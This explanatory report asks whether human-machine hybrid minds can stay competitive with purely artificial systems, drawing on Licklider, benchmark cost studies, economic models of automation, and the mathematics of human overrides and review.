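# Can human–machine hybrid minds stay competitive with purely artificial minds?

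## What a hybrid mind is and what staying competitive means

A human–machine hybrid mind is a system in which a human brain and an artificial system both shape the output. It competes with the pure machine system, an artificial system that does the task with no human contribution while it runs. As artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes people at one task after another, some hope that people can keep up by joining with the machines. The question is whether such a hybrid can stay competitive over the long run or whether the human part eventually stops helping.

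The question is nearly as old as the computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and would think as no brain had thought before. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent preparing to think, on tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into a common form. He thought machines could take over this preparation, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

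Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration" to machines alone, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to build the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". This range is too wide to be much of a forecast. Licklider explained why the partnership would help, but gave no basis for estimating when it would stop helping.

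### The range of couplings

Most people who work with AI are loosely coupled to it, meaning that they exchange messages with it through a screen, a keyboard or speech. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft contract, reads it and types back corrections forms a loosely coupled hybrid with the chatbot. Under tight coupling, which Licklider wanted, brain and machine exchange signals so fast and directly that they work as one thinking system.

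An implant does not guarantee tight coupling, even though implants seem like the obvious way to achieve it. A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used one from the company Neuralink to move a cursor and play chess on a laptop. The device did the job of a mouse, and everything the laptop sent him still came through his eyes.

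Gradual replacement goes further. In the standard thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, while the patient goes on thinking. Emulation, at the far end of the range, is a working copy of a particular brain run on a computer. An example would be a detailed scan of a woman's brain that runs as software and has her memories.

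How closely a person and a machine are joined depends on where decisions are made as well as on wiring. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sort hybrids by where decisions are made. In some hybrids, people and programs keep separate roles and a degree of autonomy, as colleagues do. In others, which they call "Centaurian", the boundary between the parts blurs and the decision has a more unified source. They leave it as an empirical question whether a system with a Centaurian design works that way or whether the person decides alone with a computer's help.

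### Where a hybrid stops being one

The definition requires both parts to shape the output. We can test for this by replacing the person with automatic approval of everything the machine produces. If the output stays the same, the person was only watching a purely artificial system.

Some office work is already close to this line. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) classified professionals by who selects what to do and who works out how to do it. Those they call "self-automators" leave both to the AI. A self-automator who forwards the result unread contributes only the initial request. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a research laboratory can likewise keep a human "ceremonially" in the loop without giving that person any real influence.

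Licklider's definition of symbiosis was stricter. It left out what he called "humanly extended machines", in which engineers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and left people to do whatever the machine could not. He excluded them because the people were there more to help than to be helped. These systems still count as hybrids under the broader definition, because their operators change the output. But the operators have a much smaller role than Licklider hoped for, and a hybrid could stay competitive in this form without its human part having much influence.

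Whether a system counts as a hybrid also depends on when its human and machine parts contribute. Ciancarini and Pareschi discuss an experiment in which four elite chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. A grandmaster who then plays without the program is an unaided person, however much he learned from it. Similarly, AlphaZero plays as a pure machine system because the engineers who built it finish their work before the game starts. An AI agent that receives a goal and finishes the job alone is also a pure machine system. Once gradual replacement has removed a person's last biological neuron, the result is no longer a hybrid, whether or not it is still the same person.

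### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a person scores 60 on a test, a machine scores 80, and the two together score 75. The person gains 15 points from the collaboration, but anyone who already had the machine would lose five by adding the person.

Researchers use two words for these two comparisons. Augmentation means that the hybrid does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write them as differences, where P is performance, H the human and A the artificial system:

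- augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

The invented scores are close to real ones from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, reported by MIT's business school, Sloan.

| | Person alone | Machine alone | Both together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 80 | 75 | +15 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews (% correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |

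*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) splits synergy into two conditions. The final answer must be right more often than the person's own answer, which is ordinary augmentation, and more often than the machine's, which the paper calls "AI augmentation". Only the second condition bears on whether hybrids can keep up with machines, and most experiments do not test it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, but only 171 of those effects came with a score for the AI alone. Teams beat unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations across the full set, but in the 171 comparisons they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever partner was better alone.

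So a headline such as "AI makes doctors more accurate" normally describes augmentation, and the doctor and AI together may still be less accurate than the AI alone. Results also vary a lot around the average, and some combinations do achieve synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work into separate sub-tasks, though they caution that this is a correlation.

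### Three meanings of "competitive"

People who argue about whether hybrids can compete often have different contests in mind.

In a contest for *the best result on a task*, only quality counts. Synergy is almost enough to win, but a hybrid that improves on its own AI can still lose to a better AI working alone.

*The best result for the same money and time.* A hybrid has to pay for its human part, in wages and in waiting.

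*Survival when rivals are free to drop the human.* This asks what remains after competitors have tried doing without people.

A hybrid can win the first contest and lose the second. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or planning a factory schedule. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) gave 220 of these tasks to GLM 5.2, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and compared the work it did alone with that of unaided experts and experts who used AI. With the results for each occupation group weighted by its economic share, GLM 5.2 matched or beat the unaided experts on roughly 58% of tasks. It matched or beat the experts with AI about half as often, so the hybrids produced the better work on about seven tasks in ten.

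The machine alone, however, is much cheaper. An average run of GLM 5.2 cost $1.92. On the tasks where it matched unaided experts, their time was worth from about $45 a task in sales to about $310 in production, and using AI cut expert time by only about 23% on average. Even counting the cost of its failed runs, the machine produced work as good as the hybrid's for less than $10 apiece. Where it matched the hybrid, it also took about 84% less time. Hiring an expert with AI still makes sense for a client who needs the best possible report, but probably not for one who wants as many good reports as $1,000 will buy.

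The experts used Anthropic's Claude models, so part of their lead over GLM 5.2 may be due to Claude, and the comparison does not establish synergy. The $10 figure leaves out the cost of identifying the good reports. When Zeinali and colleagues credited the machine only with tasks on which it matched the assisted expert in at least three of four runs, the value of its successes no longer covered the cost of running it.

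In a hybrid, the person often has to find the machine's failures, which is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that, ignoring quality, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than an expert. Once an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures, the work was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster and 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the machine's attempt. Lijo (2026) concludes in *Counting the Bandages* that if a person reviewed everything, even a GPT-5 that never made a mistake could make the work only 3.6 times faster.

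That does not make the reviewer a waste of money. In Lijo's model of checking, a careful worker should keep checking as long as the machine's error rate exceeds

κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, R is the time needed to repair it, and c is the time it costs somebody later if it slips through. With five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to clean up after a missed one, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that error rate, the human check pays for itself. Below it, the check costs more than it saves. High stakes lower the threshold and keep people useful for longer; a better machine eventually passes under it anyway.

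Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, give a more general reason why hybrids can cost less. Each further step in AI accuracy tends to cost more than the last, so a firm may find it cheapest to buy a fairly accurate system and pay people to handle the rest, even when full automation is technically possible. For computer vision, they estimated that most of the worthwhile savings for individual firms came from partial automation. But when one AI service spreads the cost of development over many firms, more accurate systems become worthwhile in their model, and people do a smaller share of the work.

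The third contest is harsher than the second because rivals determine how quickly the hybrid must act. Licklider gave the example of a military commander who could not safely count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. If the other side's machines decide in seconds, a wiser decision that takes longer than ten minutes comes too late to matter. Conversely, a law that requires a human signature can keep a hybrid in business after it has lost on both quality and cost.

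### Three periods, and the long run

In 2023, Jan Kulveit and co-authors proposed that each field passes through up to three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform machines, though machines eventually begin to help a little. In the hybrid period, which they call the "cyborg period", people and machines are comparable in power but have different strengths, so teams of both outperform either alone. In the machine period, the human contribution is negligible or harmful. At the time, they placed leading a company in the human period, programming and trading arguably in the hybrid period, and chess, the standard example, in the machine period.

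The hybrid period starts and ends at different times in different fields. It can be very short, a field can skip it, and some fields may never leave it. So whether hybrids are still competitive at any given moment depends on the field.

A rough way to tell the periods apart is to look at how a project's budget, say $1,000, is best divided between people and machines. In the human period, nearly all of it should go to people. In the hybrid period, each should get a substantial share. In the machine period, moving one more dollar from machines to people makes the result worse. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) estimates such a split by simulation. At realistic speeds of work, the cheapest teams still spend more on developers than on AI agents, which would place software in the hybrid period. As agents become more capable, spending shifts towards them.

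The periods can overlap, because the useful human contribution can move instead of disappearing. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that once strong engines entered chess teams, skill at choosing moves counted for less, while skill at selecting and tuning the engines counted for more. The same field can be in the machine period for one job and in the hybrid period for the job one level up, so anyone who claims that people have become useless in a field has to specify which job they mean.

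In this report, the long run begins once machines match people at every separate skill, whenever that happens. Economists use the term differently. When Li and colleagues call partial automation a long-run outcome, they mean the level of automation firms settle on given what accuracy costs. Before machines match people at every skill, a hybrid can have an advantage because the person does what the machine cannot. Afterwards, it has an advantage only if the person improves the result even though the machine could do every part of the job equally well.

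## What human thinking can add to a capable machine

A hybrid can only beat a pure machine system if the person contributes something that the machine lacks. The argument that people will do so, at least for a while, has three premises:

1. People and machines make different mistakes.
2. People have some knowledge that the machine cannot get.
3. Combining the two costs less than it gains.

### Different mistakes

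Suppose a doctor and a program each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. The program gets 900 right and the doctor 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor will correctly diagnose about 80 of the 100 patients the program gets wrong. So together they could in principle get about 980 right, even though the doctor is less accurate than the program.

To get there, the doctor has to overrule the program in the right places. An override is a case in which the person replaces the machine's choice with another. If the doctor accepts every diagnosis on which the two agree, it follows from the definitions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that the pair beats the program exactly when

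overrides that fix a mistake > overrides that introduce one.

A doctor who fixes half of the 80 mistakes can therefore spoil up to 39 of the 180 diagnoses that only the program got right and still improve on the program's accuracy. A more accurate program leaves the doctor fewer mistakes to fix and more correct diagnoses to spoil. At 99% accuracy, the doctor can rescue only eight patients and could harm 198. To improve on that program, even a doctor who rescues all eight must accept its diagnosis in at least 191 of the 198 cases.

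To decide which diagnoses to overrule, the doctor has to know something about the case at hand, beyond both parties' average accuracy. The same paper cites a proof by Peng and co-authors that a rule based only on overall accuracy generally cannot produce synergy. It also describes a "dominance trap", drawn from seven clinical case studies, in which people may correct an algorithm less when it far outperforms them, even though those corrections are the only thing they could add.

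People and AI models often make different kinds of errors, according to research reviewed in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026). But these differences may not help unless the person is better than the machine on some type of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a proof by Donahue and co-authors that if one party is never worse than the other on any type of case, the pair cannot beat that party. The proof assumes that on each type of case the pair does no better than its better member.

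Numerical estimates can break this assumption. If the true value is 100, the person guesses 90 and the machine guesses 106, their average is 98, which is closer than either guess. For unbiased estimates, giving the person some weight helps exactly when

ρ < s_m / s_h

where ρ is the correlation between the two parties' errors, and s_m and s_h are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the machine's and the human's errors. A person whose errors are twice as large as the machine's still helps if the correlation is below 0.5. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker has strategies that guarantee a gain, though they note that people routinely miss such gains in practice.

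So a person can be worse than the machine at every type of case and still be useful, but less so as the machine's lead grows. If the machine's errors are a tenth the size of the person's and unrelated to them, the person's guess should get a weight of about 1% in the combined estimate, and including it cuts the average squared error by about 1%.

### Knowledge the machine lacks

Different information is one reason for different mistakes. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a piece of information, v, as the most it can reduce the expected loss from a decision when somebody uses it perfectly. They mainly ask what the machine adds to the person. To know whether a hybrid can beat the machine, we have to turn their formula around. If H is what the person knows and A is what the machine reports, the person's knowledge adds

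v(H | A) = v(H, A) − v(A).

H can add a lot even when it is worth nothing by itself. Take a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, and a treatment that makes sense only if the chance of disease is above 50%. At the bedside, a doctor notices a sign that is 50 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, which raises the chance to about 5%, still too low to treat. A program finds an equally telling pattern in the patient's records, which by itself also raises the chance to about 5%. If the two clues are independent, together they raise it to about 71%, and the doctor should treat the patient.

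Making the program smarter doesn't give it the bedside observation. Amin and colleagues consider a machine that improves by drawing more information from a fixed pool of accessible sources, so it gets no information from outside that pool. The weak point is the assumption that the pool is fixed, since a hospital can enlarge it by installing a camera.

### The cost of combining

Now suppose the doctor's suspicion and the program's alarm both come from the same blood test. The alarm adds no new evidence, so the chance of disease is still about 5%. A doctor who mistakes the alarm for independent confirmation will put the chance at 71% and treat somebody who is probably healthy. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

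Amin and colleagues worked out what happens to people who make it as their machines improve. When the person and the machine share little information, the hybrid has synergy at first, but later the machine does better alone. When they share a moderate amount, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, a better one brings synergy, and a still better one should decide alone. When they share most of their information, synergy never occurs.

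In all these cases the machine alone eventually outperforms the hybrid, provided that the machine keeps improving and people get no better at using it. The person's private knowledge may still be valuable at that point, but the hybrid falls behind because the person combines that knowledge badly with the machine's. Better training or a better interface could therefore keep the hybrid ahead for longer.

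Combining human and machine work also takes time and attention. Ferrario and colleagues object that research on synergy usually ignores the size of the gain and the effort, training and monitoring needed to achieve it. In the *GDPval* estimates, expert review used up most of GPT-5's speed advantage, and a slightly more accurate answer may not be worth the extra time.

### What a machine would need to replace the person

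Licklider gave people many jobs in his partnership between people and computers. One was to remember that somebody had done relevant work "back in 1947" and to know which journals might have printed it. Search engines now do this. Another was to set the goals, which people would do "of course, at least in the early years".

The economist Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still set the goals by deciding which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A machine could learn to choose promising hypotheses from a record of which past choices succeeded. But no amount of data can show that it is correct to prefer a malaria vaccine to a better telescope, so to choose the purpose of the research, the machine needs an instruction or a good model of what its client would want.

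Setting a goal at the start isn't enough to make a person part of a hybrid mind. People keep a role during the work only if the goal has to change along the way, as when an architect's client learns what she wants by looking at drafts. To replace her, a machine would have to predict her reactions so well that asking her no longer improved the house.

Handling rare cases is another job traditionally given to people. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Licklider also wanted people to handle very unlikely situations, and pointed out that their probabilities add up. If 1,000 unrelated things could go wrong, each with a one in 10,000 chance, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will.

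In Meehl's example, a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema fails when that person breaks a leg, because it has no variable for injuries. To correct the prediction, a machine would need to know about the fracture and have enough general knowledge to see that it makes the trip unlikely. Language models have plenty of such knowledge, so in these cases the person's remaining advantage is mostly hearing the news first. People also need to recognise which exceptions are real, because someone who sees exceptions everywhere will introduce more mistakes than they fix.

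*Private and physical information* is harder to replace with intelligence alone. A doctor sees that a patient looks exhausted, or a sales representative hears a customer hesitate. To get the same information, a machine would need a sensor in the room, access to the right files or somebody's permission. Private information is therefore probably the human contribution that will last best as machines get better at reasoning. It can also be the easiest to replace when a simple device can collect it. For example, a networked thermometer could replace the work of a nurse who only types in temperatures. People have special access to their own pains and wishes, but they can report those by answering the machine's questions, which gives them no larger part in the decision than a patient has in a diagnosis.

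The remaining thing people can add is judgment when machines disagree. This became an important human skill in chess, where the economist Tyler Cowen has listed what people add. But someone who only picks between two answers can never beat the better answer in each case, and Ferrario proves that this holds for any chain of such picks. Suppose two programs are each right 90% of the time and both are wrong 8% of the time. A perfect judge would be right 92% of the time, and would add less if the programs shared more of their mistakes.

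To do the judging itself, a machine would need a record of which program was right on which type of case. Ferrario cites a system by Hemmer and co-authors that does the judging, learning to send each case either to an AI model or to one of several human experts.

### Heylighen's global brain

Perhaps we should compare whole networks instead of one person and one machine. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen disputed the idea, discussed by the philosopher David Chalmers, that an AI could become superhuman by repeatedly improving itself. He argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through senses and movement, so a closed system cannot develop it. He also held that a network of many minds always outmatches an individual one. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only as a "Global Brain", a self-organising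 network of people, computers and other technologies.

If this is right, the best mind on Earth will be a hybrid. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reply that machines can form networks too, and they see no reason why powerful AI systems could not spread over many places. Systems that copy themselves and communicate perfectly might work more like parts of one mind than separate individuals. If there were enough of them, machines could make up most of the global brain.

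I think the reply succeeds as far as competition is concerned.

Heylighen's argument counts against a machine isolated from the world, but not against an AI system with cameras, robots and an internet connection. To show that hybrids win, he would also have to show that a network of machines and people beats the same network without the people, which is the original question on a larger scale.

### Weak links

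So far the person has helped to answer a single question, but most work has many steps. A person can be indispensable if even one of them still needs human hands or judgment, because one failed step can ruin the whole. Alex Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows most of the recipe. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board worked. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993.

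In an O-ring process, the qualities of the steps multiply, so ten steps of quality 0.9 give a product of quality 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If a person perfects one step, the product's quality rises by only about 0.04. If machines have already perfected the other nine steps, the same human improvement raises it from 0.9 to 1, a gain about two and a half times as large.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can also do the remaining tasks better because they have more time. If machines take over eight of ten tasks, someone who spent an hour on each can now spend five hours on each of the remaining two. As a result, labour income can rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating several tasks may be profitable only if they are automated together, so a person's role might shrink in jumps rather than gradually.

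Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (h^r + m^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, h is the human input, m is the machine input, and r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). When r is positive the inputs are substitutes, and when it is negative they are complements. With h fixed at 1, output grows as follows:

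| Machine input m | Substitutes (r = 1) | Complements (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 |

At m = 100, doubling the human input raises output by 1% in the substitutes column and by 98% in the complements column. Doubling the machine input in the complements column adds only about half a percent, so almost all further progress in that case has to come from the human input.

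*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is closest to the r = −1 column, where the elasticity is 0.5. That estimate covers machines and workers in general, so it may not hold for a person working with an AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, also uses a single constant for this, but warns that the real pattern is likely to be richer and to change over time.

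Jones and Tonetti apply the same logic to the many tasks in an economy. In their model, even if every task but one had unlimited output, total output could not exceed the output of the remaining task. In a simulation that continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that limit output. These dates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic".

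### When a machine can do the last step

The complements column assumes, but does not show, that people are indispensable. Choosing a negative r for people and machines means that output is zero whenever h is zero, however large m becomes. Scarcity keeps the human step valuable only until a machine can do it, and from then on a purely artificial rival has no weak link.

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models the shift from partial to full automation using tasks made of two complementary sub-tasks. If only people can do one of them, better machines make human work more valuable, and labour's share of income rises towards 100%. If machines can do both, they become substitutes for people, and labour's share falls towards zero. Growiec gives the example of photography, where Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak and Instagram began with a team of 15. The comparison is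 loose, since Instagram doesn't make cameras, but it shows how few people a service needs once machines can do every step.

A machine can outproduce the hybrid even if it does the human step inefficiently. In the earlier complements case, 100 units of machine capacity and one person together produced 0.99. Suppose a new machine can also do the person's step, but needs ten units of capacity to match one person. With about 24 units on its old step and 76 on the new one, it produces 5.8 without human help, almost six times as much as the hybrid. Adding the person back raises output to 6.3, a gain of 10%. With 1,000 units of capacity, the person would add only 1%.

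Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a general version of this. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, or without its price rising indefinitely. All bottleneck work is eventually automated in his model. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output becomes

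Y = A(Q + αL)

where Q is computing power, L is human labour, α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour, and A converts computing power into output. People used to multiply what computers could do. Now they only add to it, and their wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

Restrepo argues that the economy would become lopsided if people specialised in whatever they do relatively best, as countries do when they trade. Machines' output would keep growing while people's output stayed fixed, so it would soon be worth moving some machines into the work people do. People may keep what he calls supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which the economy can grow without. But they would keep it because computing power is more valuable elsewhere, which is weak evidence that hybrids are competitive.

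Human thinking could add something to a capable machine and still be worth less than it costs to sustain. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it didn't pay for their feed.

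Scarcity also gives firms more reason to automate the human step. In the complements column, nearly all the remaining gains come from improving the person's part, so a firm should most want a machine there. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise expect that as machines take over other work, the remaining bottlenecks will make up more of the economy, and the incentive to build an AI that can handle them will grow.

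Even so, the last steps may take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives conditions under which an economy ends up partly or fully automated. In the fully automated case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly, as a power of time. For example, if the share fell in proportion to 1/t and stood at 10% after ten years, it would take another 90 years to reach 1%. People could then have work somewhere in the economy for generations, even as hybrids lost their advantage in one task after another.

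## The argument that a hybrid cannot be weaker than its machine part

When the person in a hybrid has nothing useful to add, she can accept whatever the machine proposes, and the hybrid does exactly as well as the machine alone. It does better whenever she has something to add, so a pure machine system can at best match a hybrid that uses the same machine.

A reader made this argument in the comments on *Cyborg Periods*, the 2023 post by Kulveit and co-authors that described the three periods. The reader doubted that chess belonged in the machine period, because "the human could always just play the move suggested by the engine".

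Decision theory supports an idealised version of this argument. Extra information cannot lower the expected result of someone who uses it perfectly, since she can ignore it. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a person who perfectly weighs her own evidence and the machine's always beats the machine alone, however good it becomes, as long as she has information it lacks.

The argument proves only that a person can guarantee a tie by accepting everything the machine produces. A person who does this is no longer part of the hybrid, because automatic approval could replace her without changing the output. To do better than a tie, she has to override the machine sometimes, and any override can be a mistake. So the argument assumes that she knows when to defer. It also assumes that she has unlimited attention and time.

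### When overriding helps

Suppose the person overrides the machine in a share q of cases. In all other cases the hybrid gives the machine's answer, so nothing changes. In the cases she overrides, she is right with probability h, where the machine would have been right with probability m. Therefore

change in accuracy = q(h − m).

The hybrid gains only if h is greater than m. Both numbers measure accuracy only on the cases she picks. If the machine is very accurate, m can stay high even when she picks well.

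Suppose a machine is right 99.9% of the time and a skilled person checks all its work. She flags 90% of its errors and only 1% of its correct answers. She replaces every answer she flags, and 80% of her replacements are right.

In 100,000 cases the machine makes 100 errors, and she flags 90 of them. She also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct answers. The machine is right in 91.7% of these 1,089 flagged cases and she is right in 80%, so the hybrid gets about 128 fewer cases right than the machine alone. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 99.77%.

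The same person would be a great help to a worse machine:

| Machine alone | Machine's accuracy in flagged cases (m) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% | 97.02% |
| 99% | 52.4% | 99.52% |
| 99.9% | 91.7% | 99.77% |
| 99.99% | 99.1% | 99.80% |

The human reviewer stops helping once the machine's error rate falls below about 0.28%. Further improvements to the machine barely improve the hybrid's accuracy. Even with a perfect machine, the hybrid would be only 99.8% accurate, because she would still flag 1% of the correct answers and make a fifth of those wrong.

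The table assumes her habits stay fixed, but she might flag less if she noticed how good the machine had become. To match the 99.9% machine, she would have to flag no more than 0.36% of its correct answers while still catching 90% of its errors. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* raises the same difficulty: if the person's advice is much worse than the machine's in 99.9% of cases, it may be hard to pick out the other 0.1% reliably.

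People who combine their own view with the machine's, instead of replacing its answer, can also make the result worse than the machine's answer alone. The usual cause is correlation neglect, which means counting evidence twice when the person and the machine share it. The radiologists described in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* made this mistake. The formulas of Amin and colleagues show that it can do harm even when the machine's evidence is only somewhat better than the person's. In one case, a person's own evidence is as informative as the background knowledge she starts with. If she already has 45% of the information behind the machine's report and counts it twice, the machine does better without her once its evidence is about 1.5 times as informative as hers. If she already has 67% of it, the threshold falls to 1.1 times.

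### Attention and time

Checking a machine's output takes effort, and the better the machine, the less often a check finds an error. Suppose a worker values the effort of checking a case at $1, and checking always reveals an error if there is one. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, her employer must offer more than $100 for each error she catches to make checking worth her while. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus must exceed $1,000.

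Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School said in the Wharton Human AI Research discussion that motivating people to inspect AI output gets more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that pay based on accuracy stops motivating people as the machine becomes more accurate. It also proposes a payment scheme with audits that secures some human effort at a finite cost, however accurate the machine is. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors also miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checking very accurate output can cost more than checking mediocre output.

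Even a motivated worker should limit the time she spends checking. In Lijo's model of checking, at the costs that gave the 0.85% threshold, she should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the machine errs in 10% of them, and less than a minute if it errs in 1%. Either way, about 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. A better machine saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the machine's error rate drops below the threshold.

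This works only if she judges the machine's error rate correctly. If she believes that a machine with a 10% error rate errs in only 1% of drafts, she saves about 12 minutes on each draft but causes about 46 minutes of extra work later. AI reviewers can make the same mistake. In a small experiment, Lijo had one AI model review briefs drafted by another and told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

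Good advice can also lead people to stop gathering evidence themselves. Suppose a doctor can settle a yes-or-no diagnosis with a test, but the test is worth the trouble only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. Without other clues her chance is 50%, so she runs the test and is always right. If a program then gives her advice that is right 85% of the time, the test can add only 15 points, so she skips it and follows the advice. The hybrid is no weaker than its machine part, which is consistent with the argument, but it is less accurate than the doctor was alone.

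The test in this example costs the same however sure the doctor already is. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) assume instead that removing the remaining doubt costs less when someone is nearly sure. They prove that advice then never worsens decisions on average if there are only two possibilities and the person interprets it correctly, but that it can if there are three. In their example, a patient may be at low risk, severely ill or someone whom the treatment would harm, and advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop investigating when investigating further would have improved the decision.

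Accepting the machine's choices takes time too. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 decisions needs more than eight hours, even if she changes none of them. If the machine waits for her, she slows it down. If it goes ahead without her, the machine alone makes the decisions she hasn't reached. She could agree in advance to accept every choice unseen, which takes no time, but then she contributes nothing.

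### Spending the wage on computing

Even where the never-worse argument holds, it shows only that a hybrid is at least as strong as its own machine part. A competitor that doesn't employ a person can spend the wage on a better machine.

The fixed-budget test, which helped tell the three periods apart, accounts for this. Suppose a firm spends $100 on computing, which buys 99% accuracy, and $900 on the reviewer from the table, who raises it to 99.52%. A rival spends all $1,000 on computing. If ten times the computing cuts the machine's errors by three-quarters, the rival reaches 99.75%.

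The hybrid's accuracy is 99.52%, which is higher than the purely artificial system's 99% when both have equal computing, but lower than the 99.75% the artificial system reaches with an equal budget. Adding the same reviewer to the 99.75% system would lower its accuracy to about 99.73%.

The result depends on how much the extra computing reduces errors. In this example, the hybrid keeps its lead if the larger machine makes at least 48% as many errors as the smaller one. If the person has seen something at the bedside that no sensor recorded, even a million dollars of computing may not make up for her absence.

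The comment under *Cyborg Periods* that proposes the test also requires that, in the hybrid period, neither share of the budget fall to zero even if its price changed about tenfold. So a field isn't in the hybrid period merely because human labour is cheap this year.

Another commenter applies the idea to correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult programs. The commenter guesses that $1 million of extra computing would achieve more than the best human partner, and so puts chess in the machine period. The guess is hard to check because so many of the games end in draws. But it shows how someone can accept that the human player can always copy the engine and still place chess in the machine period.

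### When a team can beat its better member

Whether the person can know when to defer depends partly on how her mistakes relate to the machine's. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine two partners' answers using each partner's confidence, and find that two things limit the gain from combining them.

One limit is the correlation between the partners' errors, meaning how much they fail on the same cases. When it is high, they tend to disagree on cases where both are close to guessing, so their confidence gives little indication of whom to follow. Above a certain correlation, no confidence-based rule beats the better partner. The other limit is how reliably each partner is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If a machine is equally confident in every answer, the person cannot use its confidence to decide which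 answers to check.

Guo and colleagues checked this against records of people and AI models labelling pictures. Across 4,000 pairings of a person with a model, accuracy rose by an average of 4.2% when the correlation was below their threshold and 0.3% when it was above, a gain they could not distinguish from zero. Gains were also larger when the partners differed more in how well they judged their own reliability.

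These results support the general idea more strongly than any particular threshold. The simple formula for the threshold is exact only for partners who are barely better than chance, so it is of little use for a machine that is right 99.9% of the time. The limits also don't apply to discussions in which the partners reach an answer that neither had at the start.

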